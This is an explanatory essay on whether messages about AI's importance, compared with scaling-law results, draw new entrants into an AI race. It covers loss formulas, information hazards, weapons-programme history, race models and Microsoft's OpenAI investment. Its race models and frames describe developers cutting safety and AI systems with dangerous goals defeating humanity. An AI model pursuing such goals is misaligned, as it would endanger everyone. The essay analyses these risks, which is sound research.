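# Does telling people that AI is a big deal speed up an AI race? A comparison with the effect of scaling-law results

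## What are the two kinds of message being compared?

People who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed for years about whether discussing it publicly speeds up its development. An essay that persuades readers that AI will transform the world may also persuade some of them to build it or fund it. Technical results raise the same worry, and scaling laws raise it most. These are formulas, fitted to experimental measurements, that developers can use to predict how much a model will improve with more computing power.

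Before publishing, a forecaster who has written a scenario or a researcher who has plotted a curve wants to know whether releasing it will create entrants, meaning companies, investors or governments that start to build or fund frontier AI for the first time. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced a related question in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, released internal measurements of how well successive OpenAI models predict text. He wrote that the decision "took some consideration", because the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the concern. Someone about to publish an essay on the future of AI has to make a similar judgement with less information, because OpenAI knew who its competitors were and the essay's writer doesn't know who might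 enter.

### Importance messages

An importance message is any public claim that AI will be enormously powerful or consequential. Hopeful and alarming claims both count, because a reader learns from either that the stakes are very high.

Pachocki's post led to several importance messages within days. According to Ben Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Pachocki expects that a burst of breakthroughs in the algorithms for training AI could come as early as 2027, with AI itself contributing. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that a few hours after the post appeared, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving, starting from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. The article, published on a Chinese technology site, is itself an alarmed importance message and opens with the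 claim that AI is not leaving humanity much time.

All three are easy to understand and hard to check, and they contain almost nothing about method. Somebody who believes every word of Wang's post knows that the prize is large, but not what kind of model to train, how many chips to buy, or what a given sum of money would achieve.

### How a scaling law works

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. During training, the computer runs the model on real text, compares its predictions with the token that actually came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the right token more probable. It repeats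 this over the whole training text.

Three quantities describe the scale of a training run. Model size, N, is the number of parameters. Data, D, is the number of tokens in the training text. Compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations, commonly estimated at six per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, which by this estimate took about 5 × 10²³ operations.

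The remaining quantity is loss, the measure of error. Sebastian Raschka, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". Loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each correct token in a body of text. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 25% every time, its loss would be 1.39. At 50% the loss would be 0.69, and at 100% it would be zero. The "log-perplexity" that Pachocki published is the same quantity.

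Lilian Weng's *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026) describes a scaling law as a predictable fall in loss as model size, data and compute grow. The curve follows a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Multiplying the compute by a given factor therefore always cuts the loss by the same proportion, whatever the starting amount.

The version that became famous dates from January 2020, when Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, most of them at OpenAI, reported experiments on models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, with datasets of between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They fitted three formulas:

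- L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076, when model size is the bottleneck
- L(D) = (D₀ / D)^0.095, when data is the bottleneck
- L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050, when compute is the bottleneck and the developer divides it in the best way between model size and data

The exponents matter more than the constants N₀, D₀ and C₀, which depend on details such as how the developer cuts text into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The compute formula held as compute increased a hundred-million-fold. Design choices mattered surprisingly little by comparison. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss.

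Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.891, so the loss falls by about 11%. A thousand times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.891 three times, or 0.708 in total, so it falls by about 29%. The last two columns below apply the formula to an invented model with a starting loss of 3.0 and convert each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the right token.

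| Compute | Fall in loss | Loss, from a start of 3.0 | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0% | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| 2× | 3% | 2.90 | 5.5% |
| 10× | 11% | 2.67 | 6.9% |
| 100× | 21% | 2.38 | 9.2% |
| 1,000× | 29% | 2.12 | 12.0% |

These returns look terrible, since halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says the law became influential because it held over so many orders of magnitude, and that the small exponents played no part. The law lets a laboratory train several small, cheap models, draw a line through their losses, and estimate what a model a hundred times as expensive will achieve before spending the money, whereas an importance message gives it no way to make such an estimate.

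Kaplan and colleagues disclosed most of the formula's limits. The line has to flatten somewhere, because no model can perfectly predict text when people could have written something else. Their equations began to contradict one another at around a trillion parameters, a figure they thought could be off by a factor of ten either way. Nobody has a settled explanation of why the loss follows a power law, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) acknowledges. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) classes scaling laws as regularities within a controlled family of experiments, not universal laws of physics.

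The most important limit for an investor is that the scaling results predict loss rather than usefulness. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss could hide sudden changes in what a model can do, and they left open how far lower loss would carry over to tasks that people care about. Researchers never fully settled that question. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as remarking, when Pachocki's figures came out, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the scale. A reader of the 2020 paper could therefore learn how a given amount of compute would affect the loss, but would still have to guess whether the result was worth paying for.

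### The Chinchilla correction

Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers to put most of any extra compute into a bigger model, advice that turned out to be wrong. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and estimated the best split in three separate ways. All three came out close to even: model size and data should each grow roughly with the square root of compute, so ten times the compute means about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. They fitted the loss with a formula that makes the trade-off visible:

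L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, the second term is the loss added by limited model size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. Increasing only N shrinks the second term but leaves the third unchanged.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to how training runs were scheduled. Developers usually make the adjustments to a model's parameters smaller over the course of a run, following a set schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule length for all their models, so a model measured partway through a run looked worse than it would have after a shorter run with its own schedule. This distorted their estimate of how much extra data helped. Many of their models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters, and the line bends slightly at larger sizes.

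To test the new recipe, Hoffmann and colleagues used Gopher's compute budget to train a smaller model, Chinchilla, on more text. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and it also won on most of the other tests. This is limited evidence, since they had only these two large-scale runs to compare. Chinchilla's smaller size also made it cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens of text per parameter, where GPT-3 and Gopher had used one or two. Developers now often go far beyond 20 to get a small model that costs little to run.

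Chinchilla upheld the main finding that more compute predictably lowers the loss. Its correction showed how to get a lower loss from the same compute, which made scaling look like a better investment than before.

By late 2026, this kind of scaling, which developers call pre-training, is one of several. They also scale reinforcement learning, in which a pre-trained model improves by trial and reward, and test-time compute, the computation a finished model spends on a single question. Lorica points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Pre-training progress has also picked up again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's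 models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Twelve days before OpenAI released those loss figures, Ana Maria Constantin reported in *Stanford AI100 report* (2026) that a long-running Stanford study had found scaling to be hitting limits, but the newer figures suggest the opposite for pre-training at OpenAI.

### Claim, formula, demonstration, product

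People who recall how "scaling" affected the AI industry often have in mind something other than essays or equations, so the comparison needs to distinguish four things.

The importance message is a claim, and the scaling law is a formula. A demonstration is a working system that shows what scale can do. The standard example is GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI presented in 2020. People could read its output and form an opinion without having heard of a power law. A product is a system that customers use, and its success shows rivals that there is demand, which a formula or a laboratory demonstration cannot do. ChatGPT was both a demonstration and a product.

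The two kinds of message were mixed early on, because Kaplan's formula and GPT-3 came from the same company in the same year. A rival that began a large model in 2021 could have been reacting to either. Hoffmann and colleagues observed that many developers had trained on approximately 300 billion tokens, "following" both Kaplan's paper and the GPT-3 setup. They list GPT-3, Jurassic and Gopher at 300 billion each and a much larger model, Megatron-Turing NLG, at 270 billion. Under Kaplan's formula, data rises slowly as compute rises, so the formula wouldn't give the same round number for models of such different sizes. At least some developers therefore seem to have copied GPT-3's token count instead of using the formula. This is only a small clue, and it doesn't show how much either kind of result sped up rivals.

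Even a single document can contain both types of message. Kaplan and colleagues followed their equations with the remark that "Big models may be more important than big data", a claim that readers could understand without the mathematics and that Chinchilla later undercut. Pachocki's post also contains both a forecast and measurements, but the measurements are not a scaling law, because the published chart shows loss against date. Raschka wrote that he would love to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. That version would have let a competitor estimate how much compute OpenAI's progress took, whereas the published one shows only that OpenAI is making progress.

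### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards by the form in which the information travels, and three of those forms matter here.

A data hazard comes from detailed information. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, such as the thought that a fission reaction could power a bomb. The idea may be all the guidance a capable developer needs. Bostrom added that the "mere demonstration" that something is possible can make imitation more likely, because the imitator no longer has to wonder whether the effort is hopeless.

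An attention hazard is the risk created by drawing attention to ideas or data that people could already find. Bostrom argued that someone looking for a powerful option has a vast number of candidates to search through, so anyone who points out the best ones does part of the search for them. He therefore rejected the common defence that discussing an idea is harmless once it is public. He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress information tend to draw attention to it.

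The two kinds of message are mostly different hazards on this list. A scaling law is partly a data hazard, because a developer can directly use the exponents and the recipe for splitting a budget. It is also partly an idea hazard, because "make it bigger and it will get better" is useful even to someone who doesn't know the exponents. GPT-3 fits Bostrom's remark about demonstrations. An importance message is mostly an attention hazard. The idea that machines might one day outthink people is old and freely available, but a new essay can change who takes it seriously this year. The worry that Pachocki described, about showing competitors where OpenAI stands, fits what Bostrom called a competitiveness hazard, the risk that a rival grows stronger by learning something.

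Bostrom's typology doesn't fit perfectly, because he deliberately left out false information, and an importance message is a forecast, which may be false. A mistaken claim that AI is about to decide the next war could start a race as effectively as a correct one. Bostrom also didn't try to say how common or serious any of these harms are, so his typology can show where to look for an effect but isn't evidence that the effect exists.

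To find out whether a message or result speeds up an AI race, we need to compare what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the message or result had stayed unpublished. We also need to know the marginal effect, which is the difference one more message makes, given everything people have already said.

Kaplan's paper shows why it is hard to know what would have happened if a result had not been published. Researchers had reported power laws linking performance to the amount of data as early as 2001, and a 2017 study by Joel Hestness and colleagues had found predictable scaling across several kinds of task. Kaplan and colleagues cited this earlier work and noted that another paper with similar predictions had appeared after they finished their own. If OpenAI had kept its results private, someone else would probably have published a scaling law for language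 models anyway, somewhat later and perhaps in less complete form. The harm or benefit of publishing in January 2020 is therefore whatever followed from having the scaling law sooner and in better form, which is much less than everything scaling has led to since.

For importance messages, the marginal effect matters most, because a writer deciding whether to publish controls only the next essay. Decades of claims about AI may together have drawn a great deal of money and talent into the field, while the next essay may draw in nobody.

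## How could such a message draw in more actors, and would that make the race worse?

The worry about importance messages is that they might bring in actors who would otherwise have stayed out, and that these newcomers might make the race more dangerous. The first could happen without the second if an essay recruited many newcomers who were all too weak to affect the race.

### From laughable to serious

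People who worry about AI risk were making the recruiting argument among themselves by 2017. It ran roughly like this:

1. Most people know human-level AI from films such as *The Terminator* and find the idea silly.
2. Serious public discussion makes the idea respectable.
3. Once it is respectable, people notice that whoever builds such a system first might gain power over everyone else.
4. Those who can afford to try start trying, and those already trying hurry up.
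5. Safety researchers, who needed the extra years, don't get them.

One argument is that telling people AI is a big deal draws more actors into the race, so anyone who wants more time for safety research should keep the subject out of the mainstream. The person who made this argument wasn't sure of it, because mainstream acceptance also attracts safety researchers and government grants. Critics replied that warnings spread awareness of AI's dangers more than of its capabilities.

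A subject can become respectable without starting a race. Governments take pandemics and asteroid impacts seriously without racing to bring them about. To start racing, people must also believe that there is a prize and that only the first to finish gets it. A message that AI is important nearly always conveys the first belief, but readers may or may not add the second themselves.

In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, a January 2023 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described how a warning about AI could lead someone to help build it. In his story, someone wants a friend to care about the risks of AI. The friend has to accept both that AI could become enormously powerful within their lifetimes and that building it too quickly could be dangerous. Nobody cares about the danger without believing in the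 power, so the conversation starts there, with what is also the easier idea to understand. The friend grasps it, misses the danger, and "runs off to help build powerful AI as fast as possible" so that the right people or countries get there before the wrong ones.

Karnofsky says the friend has adopted the competition frame, in which the main question is who builds powerful AI first. In the caution frame, the main question is whether a furious race would leave everybody worse off, because AI systems with dangerous goals defeat humanity or people grab power and lock in their own values. The two camps often want opposite policies. People in the competition frame want their preferred country or laboratory to invest more and move faster, and tend to favour adversarial foreign relations, while those in the caution frame want investors and governments to put less money into AI research and the major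 powers to build trust. Karnofsky has sympathy for both frames but expects people to overrate the competition frame by default.

The friend in the story enters the race for what they take to be public-spirited reasons, so a message that AI is important could draw in people who would never have entered for the money.

The evidence for this story is thin. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like it happen in "multiple significant instances", but said he shouldn't give specific examples, so others can't check them. He worried most about people in and around governments, especially in national security, whom he saw as preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries. He also rejected the view that raising awareness of AI's dangers had done more harm than good up to then.

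### When is it worth entering?

A simple rule helps to show how importance messages and scaling laws could work together. Suppose an actor enters when it expects to gain more than it spends:

believed chance of success × believed value of success > cost

Suppose a company would have to spend $1 billion to compete, thinks success would be worth $10 billion, and gives itself a 1% chance of succeeding. Its expected payoff is $0.1 billion, a tenth of the cost, so it stays out. The table shows what happens when the company changes its mind about the value, the chance, or both.

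| What changes the company's mind | Chance | Value | Expected gain | Does it enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | $10 billion | $0.1 billion | No |
| An importance message | 1% | $50 billion | $0.5 billion | No |
| A scaling law | 5% | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | No |
| Both | 5% | $50 billion | $2.5 billion | Yes |

Each change alone makes the expected gain five times as large, which still covers only half the cost. Together they make it 25 times as large, so the company enters. Neither change can be singled out as the cause, because the company would have stayed out if either had been missing.

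These numbers are invented, and other numbers would give other results. With a 1% chance of winning the prize, the company enters once it thinks the prize exceeds $100 billion. Someone who reads and believes that AI will be worth trillions therefore doesn't need a scaling law to persuade them to enter, since even a 1% chance of $1 trillion is worth $10 billion. But the decision depends on the value the entrant expects to keep, and a reader can believe that AI will transform civilisation and still doubt that the companies building it will make much money.

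Because the rule multiplies chance by value, the same essay has a larger effect on people who already think they could succeed. Raising the value by $40 billion adds $0.4 billion to the company's expected gain if it thinks its chance of success is 1%, and $2 billion if it thinks the chance is 5%. A message that AI is important should therefore draw in more entrants if it is published after a convincing scaling law than before, at least among people who haven't already heard the message.

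Scaling laws also help the company judge the cost, because they let it estimate what loss $1 billion would buy. Without that estimate, it can't tell whether $1 billion is a sensible amount or a tenth of what it needs. The 5% remains a judgement because loss doesn't measure usefulness, but a demonstration such as GPT-3 helps with that judgement, and a rival's sales help the company estimate the value.

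The rule fits companies better than governments. A government may enter mainly to stop a rival from winning, in which case the value of success is the difference between winning and losing to that rival. That difference can be enormous even if the technology makes no money, which is why framing AI as a competition gives governments such a strong motive to enter.

Believing that AI is dangerous should discourage actors from entering the race. The company with a 5% chance of winning and a $1 billion cost stays out again if fear of disaster lowers its estimate of the value of winning from $50 billion to below $20 billion. But this fear deters only actors who think staying out would avoid some of the danger. An actor who expects a rival to build the system anyway, and any disaster to hit everyone, faces much of the danger whether it enters or not.

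A public message that AI is important may also limit its own effect, because it reaches all the potential entrants at once. A company that expects ten others to respond should lower its estimate of its own chance of success.

### Two precedents from weapons programmes

Al-Qaeda left a rare written record of why it took an interest in a technology. On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, that the group had noticed biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by worrying repeatedly, in public, about how simple they were to make. The two men started a programme the following month. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center, quotes the message. It was among the files on two computers that Alan Cullison, a reporter for *The Wall Street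 Journal*, bought in Kabul after the US-led operations in Afghanistan began in 2001. The seller claimed that the computers came from Atef's office.

This is a very clear example of an attention hazard, and Zawahiri had no obvious reason to exaggerate his enemies' influence in a private message. But al-Qaeda was interested in weapons of mass destruction before he wrote it. Osama bin Laden had called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998, and the organisation had a committee for acquiring them. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced the interest to a demonstration instead, the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway by the cult Aum Shinrikyo. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that Zawahiri may have been thinking of a television appearance in November 1997, when William Cohen, the US defence secretary, held up a bag of sugar to show how small an amount of anthrax could devastate Washington,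 but nobody has confirmed this.

The warnings Zawahiri described also conveyed more than importance. He had learned that the weapons were extremely destructive, which raises the value in the entry rule, and that they were supposedly easy to make, which raises the chance and lowers the cost. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a public warning that AI will decide the balance of power and that anybody with enough chips can build it. Al-Qaeda's programme largely failed because the group couldn't recruit suitable scientists or obtain what it needed, so the entrant that the warnings may have helped to create wasn't a capable one.

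Silence also carries a risk, because outsiders can notice that information is being withheld, as the history of the atomic bomb shows. American physicists began trying to stop publication on nuclear fission in the spring of 1939. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's account, leading American and British physicists agreed. Frédéric Joliot, France's foremost nuclear physicist, refused, and most papers kept appearing for about another year. The restrictions then became tight enough for outsiders to notice. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" and observed that *The Physical Review* had so little to print that it came out once a month instead of twice.

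Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, noticed the missing papers too and concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union urgently needed its own, as the physicist Rudolf Peierls recounted in The New York Review of Books in 1995, in a review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. The encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* mentions a series of letters he sent to scientists and officials while serving at the front. Flyorov could infer that the project existed only because papers had appeared regularly before. An AI laboratory would leave the same kind of gap if it suddenly stopped publishing its scaling results, but not if it had never published any.

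Peierls thought it unclear whether Flyorov's letter would by itself have made a difference to the Soviet bomb project. Soviet intelligence had also obtained the Maud Report, in which a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says that the report reached Moscow in October 1941 and that nobody acted on it. The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a project on 28 September 1942, after further intelligence about German work, but it stayed small. As late as May 1945, Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, were asking for only another 400 people. After Hiroshima, Stalin turned the project into a crash programme, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it in one way or another.

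So the Soviet Union left an accurate technical report unused for almost a year, but responded to a working bomb with an immense effort within weeks. If AI companies behave the same way, demonstrations should attract far more entrants than either essays or formulas do. The comparison is imperfect because, by the time of Hiroshima, the war in Europe had ended and the Soviet Union could spare people and factories that it couldn't in 1941. In the entry rule, the cost had fallen while the chance and the value had risen.

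Holloway's interview also contains a wartime parallel to publishing a scaling law. Before the German invasion, the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated for themselves how much material a bomb would need. They used a method Peierls had published and stressed how important his paper had been to them. Peierls later recalled wondering whether to publish it. The paper gave two rivals a way to do the calculation, but the invasion stopped their work before much came of it.

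### A model of the race itself

Suppose that a message does bring in another competitor. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model that shows what might follow. A number of teams, n, compete to build the first powerful AI. The other ingredients are:

- **Capability, c.** Each team has a random level of skill and resources between 0 and a maximum, μ.
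- **Safety, s.** Each team chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **Score, c − s.** The team with the highest score builds its AI first, so precautions cost a team part of its lead.
- **Disaster.** The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- **Enmity, e.** A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins. At e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

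The maximum capability, μ, determines how much being reckless can improve a team's chance of winning. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, that rarely changes who wins, but if they range from 0 to 1, a reckless team can overtake almost any other team.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the easiest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. For example, a team might know its budget exactly but have no idea how hard AI is to build. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

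Now let one team reduce its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s × e, so it gains εse/μ. On the other hand, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting safety when the gain and the loss are equal:

s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

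If the formula gives a number above 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the probability of disaster is 50%. A third team raises it to 67%, a fourth to 75% and a fifth to 80%. Each new team adds less risk than the one before. In this version of the model, a message that draws in a third team raises the probability of disaster by about 17 percentage points, while one that draws in an eleventh raises it by less than one.

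When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks, and a team with capability x chooses s = x / (en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the best team chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. This is the highest level of safety at which the runner-up would gain nothing by cutting its own safety to overtake. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with enmity at 1.

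| What the teams know | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Extra teams usually raise the probability of disaster. The exception is in the middle row, where going from two teams to five cuts it from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak one is less likely to win when there are more teams. The exception disappears at lower values of μ.

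Less enmity makes the outcome safer whatever the teams know. With five teams, μ = 1 and no information, halving the enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the probability of disaster from 80% to 60%. An importance message could therefore do harm without increasing the number of teams (n) if it raises the enmity (e) by persuading existing teams that a rival's victory would be intolerable, as people in the competition frame tend to think.

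Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make things worse. The teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. At the maximum enmity (e), it is at least as dangerous for teams to know everybody's capability as to know only their own, but it can be safer when both e and μ are low.

The worry about newcomers is weaker in the case where everyone knows everything, because only the gap between the top two teams matters and an entrant that plainly ranks third or lower changes nothing. Someone who has just read an essay and knows nothing about training large models would probably be such an entrant, at least for the first few years.

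### When luck decides the winner

In the model above, the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is microscopic. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption. They kept most of the structure, limited the race to two states, and let the state with the lower score win sometimes:

probability that state 1 wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

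Here the lead is state 1's score minus state 2's, and m is called decisiveness. At m = 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives state 1 a 55% chance at m = 1, a 77% chance at m = 6, and a 98% chance at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the race approaches the one Armstrong and colleagues described.

More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because dropping a precaution does more to raise a state's chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues proved this for states that know nobody's capability and for states that know only their own. When both states know each other's capability as well as their own, they proved only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than an extremely random one.

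The danger of information also depends on decisiveness. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are closely matched and abandon their precautions. If luck plays a large part, even close rivals gain too little from recklessness to justify the added risk, so openness makes the race safer on balance. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, openness is more dangerous only when m is above about 6.

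Pachocki took a step towards this kind of openness when he published measurements of how well successive OpenAI models predict text. According to the race model, those figures would have made rivals more careful if they learned they were well behind or thought luck would decide the outcome, and less careful if they learned they were close in a race that a small lead could settle.

Scaling laws could affect decisiveness directly. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the same work, points out that a developer's existing lead is likely to be more decisive if progress comes from scaling up compute with known algorithms. If researchers are still searching for the right algorithm, a poorer laboratory might get lucky. A trusted scaling law could therefore make a race more dangerous even without new entrants, by convincing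 existing developers that each extra dollar improves their chances. A message about AI's importance has no comparable effect, because people can know that the prize is large without knowing how effort affects their chances of winning it. Scaling might also reduce the danger. If a few companies can afford far more compute than the rest, the gaps in capability widen, as they do when μ is high, and recklessness does less to make up for having less money. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

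Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built intercontinental missiles as fast as it could. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had over 1,000. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme from 1971 until it dismantled it around 1990, and no rival raced to match it. Khrushchev's boast shows that a false claim can speed up a race. But the boast was about who was ahead, and its audience already knew that the weapons mattered, so we can learn little from it about the effect of essays on the importance of AI. The cases also can't test the model, because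 Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them to illustrate it.

In the earlier model, a team that loses the race can't hurt anyone, however careless it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax this assumption, which matters for weak entrants. They let the loser's safety count too, as it would if a laggard ran dangerous tests or released a flawed system of its own, so overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. If the two count equally, enmity is at its maximum, and neither state knows either side's capabilities, both states can end up choosing half the safety level they would choose if only the winner's mattered. Each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it relies more on the other's. Weaker states become somewhat more careful because their choices now matter even when they lose, but free-riding has a stronger effect.

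A weak newcomer therefore adds almost no danger if only the winner's system can cause a disaster, but it is a real problem if anyone's system can. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a related model that gives some reason to expect restraint. In that model, if a state that is behind is weak or only moderately hostile to the leader, it doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up.

### Which assumptions do the work?

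Both race models take the number of teams as given. Armstrong and colleagues choose it by hand, and Emery-Xu and colleagues fix it at two, so neither model offers evidence that a message draws in more actors. The claim that it does rests on Karnofsky's undisclosed examples, a memo from a failed weapons programme, and common sense.

In these models, "information" means knowledge of how capable the teams are, so the information results also don't prove that importance messages are dangerous. All the teams in the models already know that the prize is enormous. Telling them again would change nothing unless it also increased the number of teams or the enmity between them.

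The pressure to be reckless comes from the rule that a team gives up one unit of performance for each unit of safety. If some safety work also makes an AI system more useful, or sacrifices very little performance, a team loses less by being careful and the race to the bottom slows down. In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager noted that leading AI laboratories regularly published results about their capabilities and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to what the earlier model predicts. They took this as a sign that luck matters in AI development. It could equally mean that those laboratories sacrificed little performance for safety, or that they didn't yet believe they were in a winner-takes-all race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager cautioned readers against relying heavily on any single model, including their own.

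The models are also too optimistic about the kind of entrant Karnofsky described, because they assume that every team understands the risk of disaster and weighs it correctly against the prize. Karnofsky's friend has heard about the prize but missed the risk, so he or she has no reason to spend anything on safety. One such team could do more damage than the formulas suggest if it were good enough to win, or if a losing team could cause a disaster.

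Both models give the probability that the race ends in disaster, but not the year in which it ends. They can therefore help to show whether an extra competitor would make the others less careful, but they can't show whether AI would arrive sooner.

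## What persuaded Microsoft to pay for scaling?

Microsoft refused OpenAI a large increase in computing power in 2017 and was still reluctant in January 2018, but in July 2019 it invested $1 billion in the company. This change of mind can be followed closely because two lawsuits made Microsoft's private emails public. One was the US government's antitrust case against Google, and the other was a suit against OpenAI and Microsoft by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. The Seattle technology news site GeekWire went through more than 200 documents from the Musk case. Musk's side picked the exhibits to support his claims, so the record is partial. But most of the executives' emails date from years before the suit, and in them the executives were discussing whether to spend money.

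### Large claims and a $300 million request

Microsoft was already heavily involved in AI by then. The AI and research division it created in 2017 grew to 8,000 people within a year. Microsoft had also been selling OpenAI discounted computing since 2016. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026) gives the terms as $10 million for $60 million worth of time on Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service. An internal slide deck from August 2016 described the arrangement as a chance to win a prominent customer from Amazon and to create a "halo effect" around Azure's new GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI.

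In June 2017 Musk asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for far more computing power. He wanted 10,000 servers with the latest GPUs so that OpenAI could train a system to beat the best human players of Dota 2, a team video game. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed up in August, promising "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI" and estimating that the computing would cost about $300 million at Azure's list prices.

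These were importance messages, sent directly to someone who could afford to act on them. Nadella told colleagues that, from what Musk was telling everyone, OpenAI was on the verge of big breakthroughs in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses humans at every kind of thinking. He also thought OpenAI was pushing AI harder than anyone inside Microsoft or among its partners. But he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing, or how it would help Microsoft get ahead.

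His colleagues were less enthusiastic. Jason Zander, a cloud executive, liked the publicity that Musk and Altman would bring but called the cost a "non-starter". Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year before and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". Microsoft declined, and OpenAI went to Google for the Dota computing.

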